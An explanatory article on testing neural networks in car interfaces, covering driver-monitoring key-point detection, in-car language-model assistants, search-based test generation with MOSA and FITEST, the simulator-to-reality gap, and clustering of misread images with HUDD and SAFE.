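# Testing deep neural networks in car interfaces: efficient test generation and robustness evaluation

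## Neural networks in the car's interface and why testing them is hard

A deep neural network (DNN) is a computer program built from many layers of adjustable numbers. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets these numbers by adjusting them repeatedly until the program's outputs fit a large collection of examples. Car makers use DNNs in the human-machine interface (HMI), the parts of a car through which driver and vehicle perceive, inform and instruct each other. For example, a driver monitoring system, usually with a camera, estimates where the driver is looking and whether the driver is tired or distracted. An in-car assistant responds to spoken or typed requests by answering them or operating the car.

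Distraction monitoring and AI assistants are now ordinary equipment in cars. EU law has required basic distraction monitoring in new vehicle types since July 2024, and the requirement is due to apply to all new vehicles from July 2026, according to TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*, a British transport-research report. In April 2026 General Motors announced that Google's Gemini assistant would go to about four million of its cars in the United States, according to The Next Web's *GM brings Google Gemini to four million vehicles*.

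### From a camera image to a warning

A driver monitoring system films the driver's face, and a neural network locates key-points in each image, which are positions such as the corners of the eyes or the edges of the lids. From the key-points, the software estimates how far the eyes are open and where the driver is looking. It then combines many frames into an estimate of the driver's state, and the car sounds a warning if that estimate crosses a limit.

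For tiredness the arithmetic is short. *InCarEmo* (2026), which presents a dataset of recordings from car cabins, uses six key-points per eye. Points p1 and p4 are the corners, p2 and p3 lie on one lid, and p6 and p5 lie opposite them on the other. The eye aspect ratio (EAR) compares the gap between the lids with the width of the eye:

EAR = (‖p2 − p6‖ + ‖p3 − p5‖) / (2 ‖p1 − p4‖)

An eye 30 pixels wide with the lids 10 pixels apart has a height-to-width ratio of 10/30, or 0.33. When the lids close to 2 pixels, the ratio drops to 0.07. The software counts the eye as closed when the ratio is below some threshold, say 0.2. The share of frames with closed eyes is called PERCLOS, which Rong, Han and colleagues (2021) describe as the most popular measure of fatigue in *Artificial Intelligence Methods in In-Cabin Use Cases*. In *InCarEmo*, a small classifier uses PERCLOS and a similar ratio for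 the mouth, which picks up yawning, to decide whether the driver is tired.

A small error in the network's output can affect the final result. If the network places the upper lid of that open eye 6 pixels too low, the gap shrinks to 4 pixels, the ratio falls to 0.13, and the software counts the eye as closed. If it places the upper lid of a closed eye 6 pixels too high, the ratio rises to 0.27 and the eye counts as open. An error in a single frame hardly changes the percentage. But an error that persists, because of the shape of a driver's eyes or light from one side, causes a false alarm when open eyes count as closed and missed drowsiness when closed eyes count as open.

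Detecting distraction depends on estimating where the driver is looking. *A Review of Driver Gaze Estimation and Application in Gaze Behavior Understanding* (Sharma and Chakraborty, 2023) distinguishes gaze direction, a line in space, from gaze zone, a coarse region such as the windscreen, the speedometer or the left mirror. Dashboard cameras mostly yield only a zone. They are less accurate than eye-tracking glasses because they sit too far away to capture fine pupil movements and are affected by the driver's posture and seat position, but few people would wear the glasses on a long drive. Software that assigns a glance at the road to the dashboard zone warns an attentive driver, while the opposite mistake may leave a driver who is reading a phone without a warning.

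The last link turns these estimates into sounds and messages. Subaru's DriverFocus gives three beeps for distraction and has three levels of drowsiness warning, which depend on how long and how much of the time the eyes are closed. It suppresses distraction warnings while the turn signal is on, since drivers look sideways to change lanes. Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025), in *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, surveyed 3,475 owners of cars with this system. Of the 1,163 who had received a drowsiness warning in the previous 30 days, 81% said they had at some time received one when they did not feel drowsy, and 12% when they were about to fall asleep. The 81% includes owners who had received only one needless warning, so it does not show what share of warnings were needless. Only 9% of the system's users recalled a time when it should have warned them of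 distraction or drowsiness but didn't, though a driver who nods off briefly without a warning may never know it.

False alarms can lead to missed detections, because drivers may turn off a system that alerts them too often. Among the 133 owners who had switched the system off in their settings and explained why, 41% named too many alerts and 40% named annoyance. The same car can also make both kinds of error. In What Car?'s road test of six cars, *Driver monitoring systems 2025* (2025), the Leapmotor C10 sounded an alert while the driver was looking at the road ahead but stayed silent while the driver looked down into their lap for three seconds.

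### From speech to an answer or an action

An assistant uses a speech recogniser to turn sound into text. In newer cars, a large language model (LLM), a very large network trained to predict text, then handles the request. For a question about the car, the software searches the owner's manual for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Automated Factual Benchmarking for In-Car Conversational Systems using Large Language Models* (Giebisch, Friedl and colleagues, 2025) describes CarExpert, a BMW system of this kind. CarExpert filters both the request and the answer, and can read the answer aloud.

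If the speech recogniser gets the driver's words wrong, the system may correctly answer a question the driver didn't ask. The search for passages can also fail. When someone asked CarExpert about the "welcome window", a small greeting on the car's screen, the search returned a passage on opening the side windows with the key, and the answer merged the two. Even when the search finds the right passage, the model can distort it. The manual describes a system that detects vehicles in the blind spot or coming up from behind in the next lane, but CarExpert's answer said its warning light meant the driver must brake immediately or swerve. A driver who did so on a motorway could cause a collision.

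An answer can also be harmful because of what it leaves out. *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (Sorokin, Vasilev and Pasini, 2026) gives the example of a driver who asks how to switch on adaptive cruise control in bad weather. This function keeps a set distance to the car in front. If the reply lists the right steps but omits the manual's warning that weather can obstruct the sensors, every sentence in it may be true, but it still leaves the driver trusting a function that may not work.

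When the request is a command, the chain ends in an action. *From Intent to Action* (2026) treats deciding whether to carry out a safety-sensitive command as a separate step before the action. An error in this step either blocks something the driver needs or permits something dangerous, such as opening the boot at speed. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) reports other hazards from an experiment with a sample of 30: refusals, actions based on badly garbled text, and commands about speed that led to a sideways manoeuvre. The slowest replies were also hazardous, even where the average delay was tolerable, because a car at 100 km/h travels nearly 28 metres every second. The experiment shows that these problems occur, but its sample is too small to estimate how often.

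### What testers mean by their terms

The system under test is the network or application that testers examine, and its boundary determines what a result means. In *Automatic Test Suite Generation for Key-Points Detection DNNs using Many-Objective Search*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2020) tested a network that IEE, a Luxembourg car supplier, had developed to detect the driver's gaze. The network takes an image of 256 by 256 pixels and returns the positions of 27 key-points. Their results cover those positions but not the warning at the end of the chain. In the DeepTest competition, the system under test took a written request and returned a written answer, so the tests did not cover mishearing.

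A test oracle decides whether an output is right or wrong. For the key-point network, the simulator that generates the faces also supplies the true position of every eye corner, and the oracle measures the distance between that position and the network's estimate. An assistant can word a good answer in many ways, so Sorokin and colleagues used a second language model as the oracle. They gave it the request, the answer and the manual's warning, and it returned 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, though it also makes mistakes.

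In a black-box test, the tester uses only inputs and outputs. For example, a tester can show the camera system a face with half-closed eyes and note whether it sounds a warning, without seeing the numbers inside the network.

Robustness is how well a network keeps its output correct when the input changes in ways that should not matter. For example, a robust network's estimate of where the corner of an eye is should not move when the sun goes behind a cloud. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it receives in use, such as when a network trained on computer-generated faces is used on a real driver in a hat. According to Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, such shifts are why systems with excellent early test results often perform below specification once deployed. The usual sources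 of shift in the cabin are covered faces, changing light and the large differences between drivers. *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware* (2025) lists these as conditions in which facial key-points alone may not be enough.

### Why ordinary software testing does not carry over

Suppose a programmer writes the rule "warn if the eyes are closed in more than 15% of frames". A tester can read the rule, try 14% and 16%, and check that only 16% triggers the warning. Testers of ordinary software also track which branches of the code their tests have run, to see which remain untested.

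Nobody has written down which patterns of pixels make the corner of an eye, so the only specification for finding one is a set of labelled examples. Tian (2021), in *Detect and Repair Errors for DNN-based Software*, attributes the failure of traditional testing and debugging to a network's lack of control flow (branches to follow) and data flow (variables to trace). A single photograph can exercise practically all of the code while leaving almost all of the behaviour untested. A programmer can repair conventional software by correcting a faulty line, but retraining a network changes numbers throughout it, and the network may then fail on images it previously handled correctly.

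Engineers therefore fall back on an average accuracy score over a set of test images. On 2,738 computer-generated test images, IEE's network had a mean error of 0.018, where 1 would be the full height or width of the face, whichever is larger. This is well below 0.05, the level above which IEE regards an error as critical, but the mean can be this low even when one key-point has a critical error. If 26 of the 27 key-points are off by 0.015 and one by 0.10, twice the critical level, the mean is still 0.018, and the point with the large error may be the edge of an eyelid. Averaging over images also hides failures in rare conditions. A network that fails only when the head is turned far to the left and tilted can score very well on a test set with few such images.

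The threshold depends on how the next component uses the key-points. On a face 200 pixels high, the 6-pixel lid error from the earlier example is 0.03 of the face's height. That is below IEE's limit for gaze detection but large enough to make an open eye register as closed.

The engineers who test the network often cannot look inside it either. Ul Haq and colleagues note that specialist suppliers usually provide key-point networks without access to their internals. Giebisch and colleagues choose black-box testing for assistants because outside firms often build them in whole or in part. Without access to the internals, engineers cannot use methods that trace an error back through the layers.

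### Two million faces

Testing every possible input would take months even in one narrow case. Ul Haq and colleagues varied how far the head nods, turns and tilts, each from −30 to +30 degrees, and chose among 10 face models. In steps of one degree, each angle has 61 values, which gives 61 × 61 × 61 × 10 = 2,269,810 images. Their simulator needed about 6 seconds per image on a desktop computer, so the full set would take about 158 days. Their tests had a time limit of two hours, enough for 1,200 images, or roughly one in 1,900.

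Even with steps of 15 degrees, the grid has 5 × 5 × 5 × 10 = 1,250 images, which is slightly over budget, and it can miss a failure confined to a band 10 degrees wide. A hundred machines would finish the one-degree grid in under two days, but adding ten levels of light and ten camera positions would multiply the work by a hundred and bring the time back to 158 days. That still leaves out glasses, beards and passing shadows. Spoken requests do not form a grid, since there is no smallest step between two ways of asking about a child seat.

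Testers have several ways to work with a small fraction of the possible inputs. In search, they treat testing as optimisation and use the error on each image to choose the next, so the 1,200 images are concentrated where the network performs badly. Search finds failures quickly, but it does not measure how often the network fails on the road, because the images are chosen for their difficulty. In selection, testers pick the existing recordings that are most worth labelling by hand.

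Testing a random sample of inputs gives an estimate of the failure rate with a margin of error. If 1,200 random images from the grid produced no failures, a tester could say with 95% confidence that the network fails on less than about 0.25% of the grid's images. The grid could still contain more than 5,600 failing images, possibly all of the same driver.

Testers can compute mathematical bounds from the network's internal numbers instead of running the images one by one. The bounds guarantee that no change within a stated range, such as any small change in brightness, can move the output by more than a certain amount. They cover every input in the range, including those nobody thought of. However, computing time can grow steeply with the size of the network, and the supplier may not give access to the internals.

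From July 2021, Audi funded a doctoral project at the University of Twente, *Development of methods and tools for AI safety verification*, to address this problem. According to its description, the few existing verification tools were unusable because they scaled badly and ran too long. The project aimed to make testing, robustness evaluation and runtime monitoring practical for interface networks. In runtime monitoring, a second program watches the network during driving and raises an alarm. The goal was assurance that networks classify correctly, for example whether eyes are open or closed, and that their estimates of quantities such as an angle are approximately correct. The university first scheduled the work to end in June 2024 and later gave December 2025 as the end date.

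The doctorate was part of KARLI, a German research project. According to Fraunhofer IOSB's *KARLI project final presentation*, KARLI had twelve partners, including Continental, Ford and Audi, and presented its results in September 2024. Its guiding hypothesis was that AI models of driver and vehicle could become good and robust enough for cars that share the driving with a person. The doctoral thesis, *Safe Journeys*, followed in July 2025 and dealt mostly with other topics, namely hidden malicious behaviour in networks and how to plan safe paths for self-driving cars.

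## Generating faces of drivers that the network misreads

In simulation-based testing, a program draws the scene that a camera would otherwise record. The tester sets the conditions, such as the angle of the head or the position of a lamp, and the program returns an image and its correct answer. In search-based testing, an algorithm chooses those conditions. It builds new tests from the ones that came closest to causing a failure, as measured by a fitness score. Ul Haq and colleagues combined the two methods to test IEE's key-point network.

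### Around the loop

Each test consists of four values: the pitch (nod), yaw (turn) and roll (tilt) of the head, and the number of a face model. IEE's simulator turns these into a picture with MakeHuman, a program for modelling human figures, and Blender, a program for rendering 3D scenes. Each face is a mesh, a surface made of small polygons. IEE's engineers marked by hand the polygon corners that correspond to the 27 key-points, so the simulator can calculate where every key-point lies in the image at any head angle. If the tests used photographs, somebody would have to mark the key-points on each one.

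The network receives only the picture and returns 27 estimates. A fitness calculator then computes an error for each key-point:

normalised error = distance between true and estimated position ÷ larger of face height and face width

On a face 200 pixels high and 150 wide, an estimate that is 10 pixels off has an error of 0.05. This is IEE's critical level, and Ul Haq and colleagues call an error severe if it is 0.05 or more. Dividing by the size of the face makes errors comparable between large and small faces. If the head turns so far that a key-point goes out of view, the point has no true position and the calculator skips it.

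The search algorithm uses the 27 errors to choose the next head angles and face models. It stops when every key-point has had at least one severe error or when time runs out. The network was trained on 18,120 images from the same simulator, so an unfamiliar image style cannot explain the failures it finds.

### One objective for each key-point

The mean error is a poor guide for the search because it can be low even when one key-point estimate is far off. If all 27 estimates in one image are off by 0.04, the mean is 0.04 but no error is severe. If one estimate in another image is off by 0.30 and the other 26 by 0.015, the mean is only about 0.026. A search that tried to raise the mean would prefer the first image, although only the second has a severe error.

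Ul Haq and colleagues therefore treated a severe error on each of the 27 key-points as a separate objective. Separate results are also more useful to IEE, which can train the network further on the key-points it predicts poorly or design the gaze software to rely on those it predicts well.

Running 27 independent searches would waste time. Splitting two hours among 27 key-points would leave less than four and a half minutes for each, enough for about 44 images, and some of that time would go to key-points that have no severe error to find. Each rendered image also gives the errors for all the key-points, so an image generated to test an eyelid may reveal a severe error at the mouth.

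A joint search can exploit this, but NSGA-II, a standard algorithm for optimising several objectives at once, works well only with two or three. It favours tests that no other test beats on every objective. With 27 objectives, nearly every test meets this condition, so the algorithm has little basis for choosing among them.

### One round of MOSA

MOSA (Many-Objective Sorting Algorithm) was developed to test ordinary programs, where each objective is a branch of code that no test has run yet. Here, each objective is a key-point instead. The algorithm keeps a population of 27 tests, initially random, and an archive of the best test for every key-point that has already had a severe error.

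Each round starts with crossover, in which the algorithm takes pairs of tests from the population and mixes their values. A face looking down and a face tilted to the left, for example, may produce one that is both. Mutation then changes some values at random, such as by turning the head four degrees further. The simulator renders the 27 new tests in just under three minutes, and the fitness calculator scores them. If a test is the first to cause a severe error on a key-point, the algorithm adds the test to the archive and removes the key-point from the list of open objectives.

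The algorithm now has 54 tests, old and new, and has to cut them back to 27. Suppose that only key-points 7 and 26 are still open, and that four of the tests have these errors:

| Test | Error on key-point 7 | Error on key-point 26 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.01 |

MOSA first keeps the test that comes closest to a severe error on each open key-point. This rule, called the preference criterion, selects A for key-point 7 and B for key-point 26. MOSA then ranks the tests that no other test dominates. One test dominates another if it does at least as well on every open objective and better on at least one. Nothing dominates C, because A beats it only on key-point 7 and B only on key-point 26. A, B and C all dominate D, so D ranks last. A, B and C have the same mean error, 0.025, so an average could not have ranked them.

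The 27 survivors are the parents of the next round. At 6 seconds an image, two hours allow at most 44 rounds.

FITEST, an extension of MOSA, shrinks the population as fewer objectives remain. With five key-points left, it keeps about five tests and renders five new ones, so a round takes half a minute. The smaller population makes rounds faster but leaves fewer parents to combine. Ul Haq and colleagues also tried two variants, MOSA+ and FITEST+, in which new tests stay closer to parents that score well on the remaining key-points.

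### What the searches found

Chance affects both the starting population and the mutations, so Ul Haq and colleagues ran each algorithm 20 times. Each run lasted two hours, by which time results in preliminary trials had levelled off. They measured success as the share of the 27 key-points for which the final set of tests contained a severe error. Their baseline was random search, which drew 27 new tests each round and kept the best.

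The four guided algorithms averaged more than 93%, or about 25 of the 27 key-points, while random search averaged 41%, or about 11. All the guided algorithms except plain FITEST reached all 27 in at least one run, and every MOSA run did better than every random one.

MOSA's margin over random search may be partly due to how the baseline was set up. If random search kept only its best single set of 27 images, as the description suggests, severe errors it found in other rounds were not counted, whereas MOSA's archive collects such errors. A random search with its own archive would have been a stricter comparison.

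MOSA also exposed errors on more key-points than FITEST did. A randomly chosen MOSA run would beat a randomly chosen FITEST run about 84% of the time, counting ties as half. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute this to FITEST's shrinking population, which leaves it less able to explore. The extra crossover rule in MOSA+ made no significant difference. MOSA and FITEST did not differ significantly in the size of the worst error they found on each key-point, and FITEST's errors were larger on some points.

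Five key-points had much larger errors than the rest. Four of them outline the mouth, which opens and closes and varies more between the face models than the eyes do. Errors there matter less for gaze detection than for detecting yawns. The fifth, key-point 7, is visible in 79% of the training images, while its mirror image is visible in 84%. Ul Haq and colleagues conclude that key-point 7 appeared too rarely in the training images, but they did not retrain the network to check, and a difference of five percentage points seems too small to explain much of the error.

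### Why 93% is not a failure rate

A key-point counts toward the 93% if just one of the hundreds of images in a run is bad, so the figure does not mean that the network gets 93% of key-points wrong. Estimating how often the network fails on the road would require head positions in the same proportions as in real driving.

Many of the errors are also unavoidable. A key-point hidden by the head has no true position and is excluded from the calculation, but one in deep shadow still has a true position because the corner of the mesh is there, even if nothing in the picture shows it. A network could only guess where such a point is from the rest of the face. Ul Haq and colleagues recommend handling these cases in the surrounding software, which could detect shadowed areas and rely on the other key-points.

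Some of the errors came from the simulator, which also serves as the test oracle, so a fault in it can look like a fault in the network. IEE's engineers examined the results closely and found that the simulator had been marking key-points in slightly wrong places, because the painted texture of the face did not line up with the mesh beneath it.

### Rules that link head pose to errors

An engineer cannot learn which conditions to avoid from a collection of misread images alone, so Ul Haq and colleagues fitted a regression tree for each key-point. Each tree splits the images by conditions on the four input values, such as whether the pitch is below 18 degrees, until the images in each group have similar errors. It then predicts that a new image will have the average error of its group.

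The trees used 3,854 images from five runs of MOSA+, or ten hours of searching. Each group had to contain at least 40 images, which limited the trees to about 26 nodes on average. To check the trees, Ul Haq and colleagues repeatedly built them on nine tenths of the images and used them to predict the network's errors on the remaining tenth. The predictions were off by 0.01 on average, a fifth of the severe threshold. Like the network's own mean error, this average may hide larger misses on the worst images.

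These are some of the rules for key-point 26, on the mouth, with a broad-faced model that has brown skin and an uneven mouth:

| Pitch | Roll | Yaw | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 18.41° | any | any | 0.04 |
| 18.41° or more | below −22.31° | below 17.06° | 0.26 |
| 18.41° or more | below −22.31° | 17.06° to 19° | 0.71 |
| 18.41° or more | below −22.31° | 19° or more | 0.36 |

The worst group covers a band of yaw less than two degrees wide, which a coarse grid could easily miss. In that band, the network misplaces the point by almost three quarters of a face on average.

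The rules are correlations, and in this case the real cause of the error was a shadow rather than the head pose. Ul Haq and colleagues confirmed this by taking an image from the worst group and moving only the light source. Light was not among the four values that the search varied, so the tree could capture the shadow only through the head positions that produced it. If the light were elsewhere, different head angles would cause errors. The direction of sunlight relative to a car changes whenever the car turns, so such a rule is mainly useful for finding images worth examining.

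### Whether real faces cause the same failures

A rendered face has smoother skin, more regular features and simpler lighting than a real one. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes how such differences can mislead testers. A simulator that is easier than reality creates false confidence because real failures never show up in it, while flaws in the simulator itself cause false alarms, so engineers spend time on failures that no driver will meet. The review covers 235 studies of simulated tests for automated driving, not for cabins. Only 61 of these measured more than one kind of effect, such as the match between camera images and the behaviour of the car, and even that does not establish which differences change the result of a test.

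Ul Haq and colleagues left real faces out of their study and cited their earlier work on road images as evidence that simulated images can stand in for real ones. *Scalable and Practical Automated Testing of Deep Learning Models and Systems* (Ul Haq, 2022) describes that comparison in full. It used three networks that predict steering angles from a camera image. Of the 100 simulated drives, 92 had a counterpart in a real recording with similar steering. A pair counted as consistent if the network's average error on the simulated drive was within 2.5 degrees of its average error on the real one. Two of the networks were consistent on about 96% and 97% of the pairs, and the third on 66%. In every inconsistent pair, the error was larger in the simulator, which makes these cases false alarms.

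The 2.5-degree tolerance is generous, since the three networks' average errors on the real test recording were between about 0.9 and 1.4 degrees. A network that erred by 1 degree on the road and by 3 degrees in the simulator would still count as consistent. The comparison also uses averages over whole drives, so it gives little evidence of whether a particular failing image would fail in reality.

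For faces, the nearest evidence is less encouraging. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, worked with three IEE networks. One locates 27 facial key-points, and the other two sort head poses into nine classes. All three had learned from rendered faces first and then from a mixture of rendered and real ones. Their accuracy on new images of each kind was:

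| Network | Simulator used for training | Accuracy on rendered faces | Accuracy on real faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-points | simpler | 43% | 80% |
| Head pose | simpler | 87% | 52% |
| Head pose | more detailed | 85% | 51% |

Testing on rendered images alone would have greatly underestimated the key-point network's performance on real faces and greatly overestimated that of the other two networks. The key-point network scored 44% on rendered faces before it was trained on any photographs, so adapting to real faces did not cause its low score. The score may be low because randomly chosen renders include more awkward angles and shadows than ordinary photographs do. The head-pose results on real faces are a rough guide at best, since they come from 500 pictures of one person, but they suggest that a more detailed simulator is not enough to close the gap between results on rendered and real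 faces.

When Fahmy and colleagues trained the networks further with random renders added to the training images, accuracy on real faces fell for the two networks that used the simpler simulator and rose for the third. Adding renders made to resemble real failures improved accuracy for all three.

Simulators cannot reproduce some real failures. Fahmy and colleagues sorted the photographs that the networks got wrong into 31 groups, searched for renders that resembled each group, and found them for 27. The detailed simulator could imitate all 11 groups for its network, and the simpler one 16 of 20. For one of the 27 groups, the similar renders did not make the network fail, possibly because the photographs showed jewellery, which the simulator could not draw. The detailed simulator was also slower, taking 100 seconds per image against 20 for the simpler one, so a two-hour search would produce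 72 images instead of 360.

Physical tests of driving systems confirm that simulation can give false confidence. *Mind the Gap!* (2021), which compared simulated and physical tests on a small-scale vehicle, found some network failures only in the real world. Cabin cameras pose another difficulty because most of them record near-infrared light, which people cannot see. Ordinary glasses are largely transparent to this light, but some lenses have coatings that block it. According to *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (2026), such lenses can hide the eyes and make software that relies on the pupils fail without warning. A simulator that renders visible light would show the eyes clearly through the same glasses.

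### Searching whole cabin scenes

*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin and Friedl, July 2026) is the most direct check in a real car. It tested five systems, two of them BMW prototypes, that use vision-language models, which process images and text together, to answer questions about a picture of the cabin, such as whether the driver is holding a phone or wearing a seat belt. The search varied the driver's build, expression and seat belt, the light, and objects such as luggage and a child seat. It rewarded scenes that produced wrong answers and scenes that differed from earlier ones, to avoid returning near-identical scenes.

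With BMW's lighter prototype, 62% of the scenes from the search led to at least one wrong answer, against 30% of random scenes. The ratio was largest, about tenfold, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash when minor mistakes were ignored (15.2% against 1.5%). In these question-and-answer tests, however, random scenes covered almost as many kinds of failure as the search did, and the search mostly produced more examples of them.

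To check whether the results held in reality, Sorokin and Friedl rebuilt 53 of the scenes in a car, with three people, a doll for the baby and real objects. This took up to six hours. They photographed each scene and gave the lighter BMW prototype the same questions about the photograph and its rendered counterpart. In 89% of the comparisons, its answers were either both right or both wrong. Disagreements were rare for the driver's expression and phone, and more common for luggage half hidden by the front seats and for a black belt on a black shirt.

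That figure supports using simulation early in development, but it is weaker evidence about failures, because agreement includes all the easy questions that the system answers correctly in both settings. If a system were right 90% of the time in each setting and its mistakes in the two were independent, the results would still agree 82% of the time. The share of rendered failures that recur in the photographs would be a better measure of whether failures carry over. The rebuilt scenes also came from only one car model.

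### Pictures from generative models

Generative image models could make rendered faces look more real, but each test image must still match its label. Sorokin and Friedl tried style transfer, which gives a render the colours and blur of a photograph. Agreement with the real car rose by 2.6%. They also tried image generators that redraw the whole scene, including GPT-Image-1 from OpenAI. The pictures looked more like photographs, but the driver's arms moved or the viewpoint changed from the front to the side. If the arm moves, the label "phone at the ear" may no longer be true, and a correct answer from the system under test would count as a failure.

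Gaze is even more sensitive, since moving the pupil by a few pixels changes the correct answer. *GazeDiT* (2026) addresses this with a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by gradually removing noise. A conventional renderer first maps where the parts of the eye must lie for the requested gaze, and the diffusion model then uses this map to generate a realistic eye. *GazeDiT* is used to train eye trackers rather than test them, but a test generator could use the same method, with the renderer fixing the correct answer and the diffusion model supplying the appearance.

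Most of the recent work on artificial cabin data is meant to give detectors more training examples. *PQ-DAF* (2025) generates pictures of distracted drivers from a skeleton that fixes the pose, and *Blinking Beyond EAR* (2025) produces artificial blinks from statistics of how people blink. Few published studies search for failures in gaze or drowsiness networks, and the IEE study is still the main example.

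Drowsiness is especially hard to search for because a detector judges it over many frames. IEE's simulator takes 6 seconds to render an image, so one minute of video at 30 frames per second would take three hours, longer than an entire run of the key-point search.

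## Finding the conditions behind the failures and retraining

Testing can leave engineers with hundreds or thousands of misread images; one of IEE's head-pose networks misread 1,580 of 2,825. The car industry's safety standards, ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448, require manufacturers to identify the situations in which a system may be unsafe and to plan countermeasures. Engineers therefore have to reduce these images to a short list of conditions, such as a head turned so far that one eye is hidden, and estimate how often each one occurs in driving.

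Checking all the images by hand is slow, and rare conditions are easy to miss. Ul Haq and colleagues' regression trees need the simulator settings behind each image, which a photograph does not have. A group at the University of Luxembourg, working with IEE, therefore wrote programs that sort misread images into root-cause clusters, groups that the network is thought to have misread for the same reason. An engineer then looks at a few images from each cluster and works out what they have in common.

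### Sorting failures by what the network relied on

Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) presented the first of these programs, HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*. They assumed that if the network gets two images wrong for the same reason, the same parts of the network caused both errors.

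HUDD runs each misread image through the network and records how strongly each neuron (a small computing unit) responds. It then works backwards from the output, layer by layer, and divides the output's score among the neurons that contributed to it. This method is called layer-wise relevance propagation. In a simple layer, a neuron's contribution is its activation times the weight of its connection to the neuron above, counting only positive weights:

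share of neuron i = (activation of i × weight of i) ÷ (sum of these products over the layer)

Suppose two neurons feed an output with a relevance of 1. Their activations are 2 and 1, and their weights are 0.3 and 0.4. The products are 0.6 and 0.4, so the first neuron receives 60% of the relevance and the second 40%.

The result is a relevance map, or heatmap, for every layer. The input layer's heatmap shows which pixels mattered, such as the pupil and part of the eyelid. HUDD compares the heatmaps of the internal layers, which can filter out irrelevant details such as the background. One of these heatmaps in the gaze network has 169 × 256 = 43,264 values.

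To measure the distance between two images, HUDD rescales their maps of a layer to a common range, squares the difference between each pair of values, adds up the squares and takes the square root. It does this for every pair of images, so 506 misread images require 127,765 distances. Hierarchical clustering then starts with each image in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds the least variation.

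HUDD also chooses the number of clusters by computing a score for each possible number. It multiplies the average distance between images in each cluster by the cluster's share of all the images, then averages the results across clusters. Suppose one cluster has 90 images that are 4 apart on average, and another has 10 images that are 2 apart. The score is (4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1) / 2 = 1.9. Splitting the large cluster into two equal halves with a distance of 2 lowers the score to 0.67, while splitting the small one into halves with a distance of 1 lowers it only to 1.23. Splitting large, loose clusters therefore reduces the score more than splitting small ones. HUDD stops where additional clusters barely reduce the score. It repeats the procedure for each layer and keeps the clusters from the layer with the lowest score.

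### What the clusters contained

Fahmy and colleagues tested HUDD on four in-car tasks, using simulated images. They counted a key-point result as wrong if its 27 points were off by more than four pixels on average. They clustered these errors separately for seven parts of the face, because a misplaced mouth and a misplaced eyebrow have little in common. This is why the last row has so many clusters. The last column assumes that an engineer inspects five images per cluster.

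| Task | Test images | Misread images | Clusters | Share of misread images to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 132,630 | 5,371 | 16 | 1.5% |
| Eyes open or closed | 4,232 | 506 | 14 | 13.8% |
| Head pose | 2,825 | 1,580 | 17 | 5.4% |
| Key-points | 2,825 | 1,554 | 71 | 22.8% |

The gaze clusters needed different fixes. In some, the gaze angle was close to the border between two classes, such as "top centre" and "top right", and more training images of that kind could help. One cluster contained eyes looking straight ahead. The network had eight classes for gaze direction but none for the middle, so it could not classify these images correctly, and the engineers would have to add a class. Another cluster contained unlikely face positions, which arose because the researchers had limited control over the simulator.

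To check the clusters objectively, Fahmy and colleagues listed settings and the values at which they expected errors, such as the borders between gaze classes. A cluster counted as explained if, within the cluster, one of these settings averaged close to a listed value and varied at most half as much as it did among all the misread images. By this measure, HUDD explained 87% of the gaze clusters, 57% of the eye-closure clusters and 88% of the head-pose clusters. The researchers left out the key-point network because they could not list such values for it.

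The test is lenient. The borders between gaze classes are 45 degrees apart, and an angle counted as "near" a border if it was within 11.25 degrees on either side. Half of all gaze angles meet this condition, so a tight cluster at a random angle would pass half the time. The figures show that the clusters are fairly uniform, but they are weaker evidence that the engineers found the causes of the errors.

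### Clustering without access to the network

HUDD needs the network's internal values, which suppliers often withhold. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) introduces SAFE (Safety Analysis based on Feature Extraction), a program that replaces the relevance maps with a description of the image itself. SAFE passes each misread image through VGG16, a public network trained to recognise objects in ordinary photographs. VGG16 turns the image into 512 numbers that reflect features such as edges and shapes, and a standard statistical method reduces them to 256.

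SAFE then groups the images with DBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for crowded regions. An image with enough close neighbours becomes a core point, and chains of neighbouring core points form clusters, which can have any shape. Images outside every cluster count as noise. For one head-pose network, SAFE required nine neighbours within a distance of 0.9 and found 20 clusters. Setting the minimum number of neighbours too high can hide rare failures. Ten images of an eye in an unusual position form a cluster if the minimum is ten or less, but if it is higher they count as noise and the engineer never sees them.

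Attaoui and colleagues compared SAFE with HUDD on the same tasks. SAFE explained a similar share of its gaze and head-pose clusters (86% and 90%) and a far larger share of its eye-closure clusters (100% against 57%). But it had split the eye-closure errors into 26 clusters instead of 14, and small clusters are more likely to be uniform. SAFE's clusters also covered more of the values at which the researchers expected errors (for gaze, 92% against 71%). Its slowest step took at most three and a half minutes, while HUDD's took up to 65. However, SAFE groups images with similar VGG16 features, which the network under test may not have used.

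The researchers also tested whether people can recognise what the images in a cluster have in common. They showed sets of 5, 10 and 15 images to 19 doctoral students. The share of correct answers was 89% with five images and 74% with fifteen, though the difference could be due to chance in such a small group. The students chose from a list of descriptions, which is easier than thinking of the right one unaided, as an engineer would have to.

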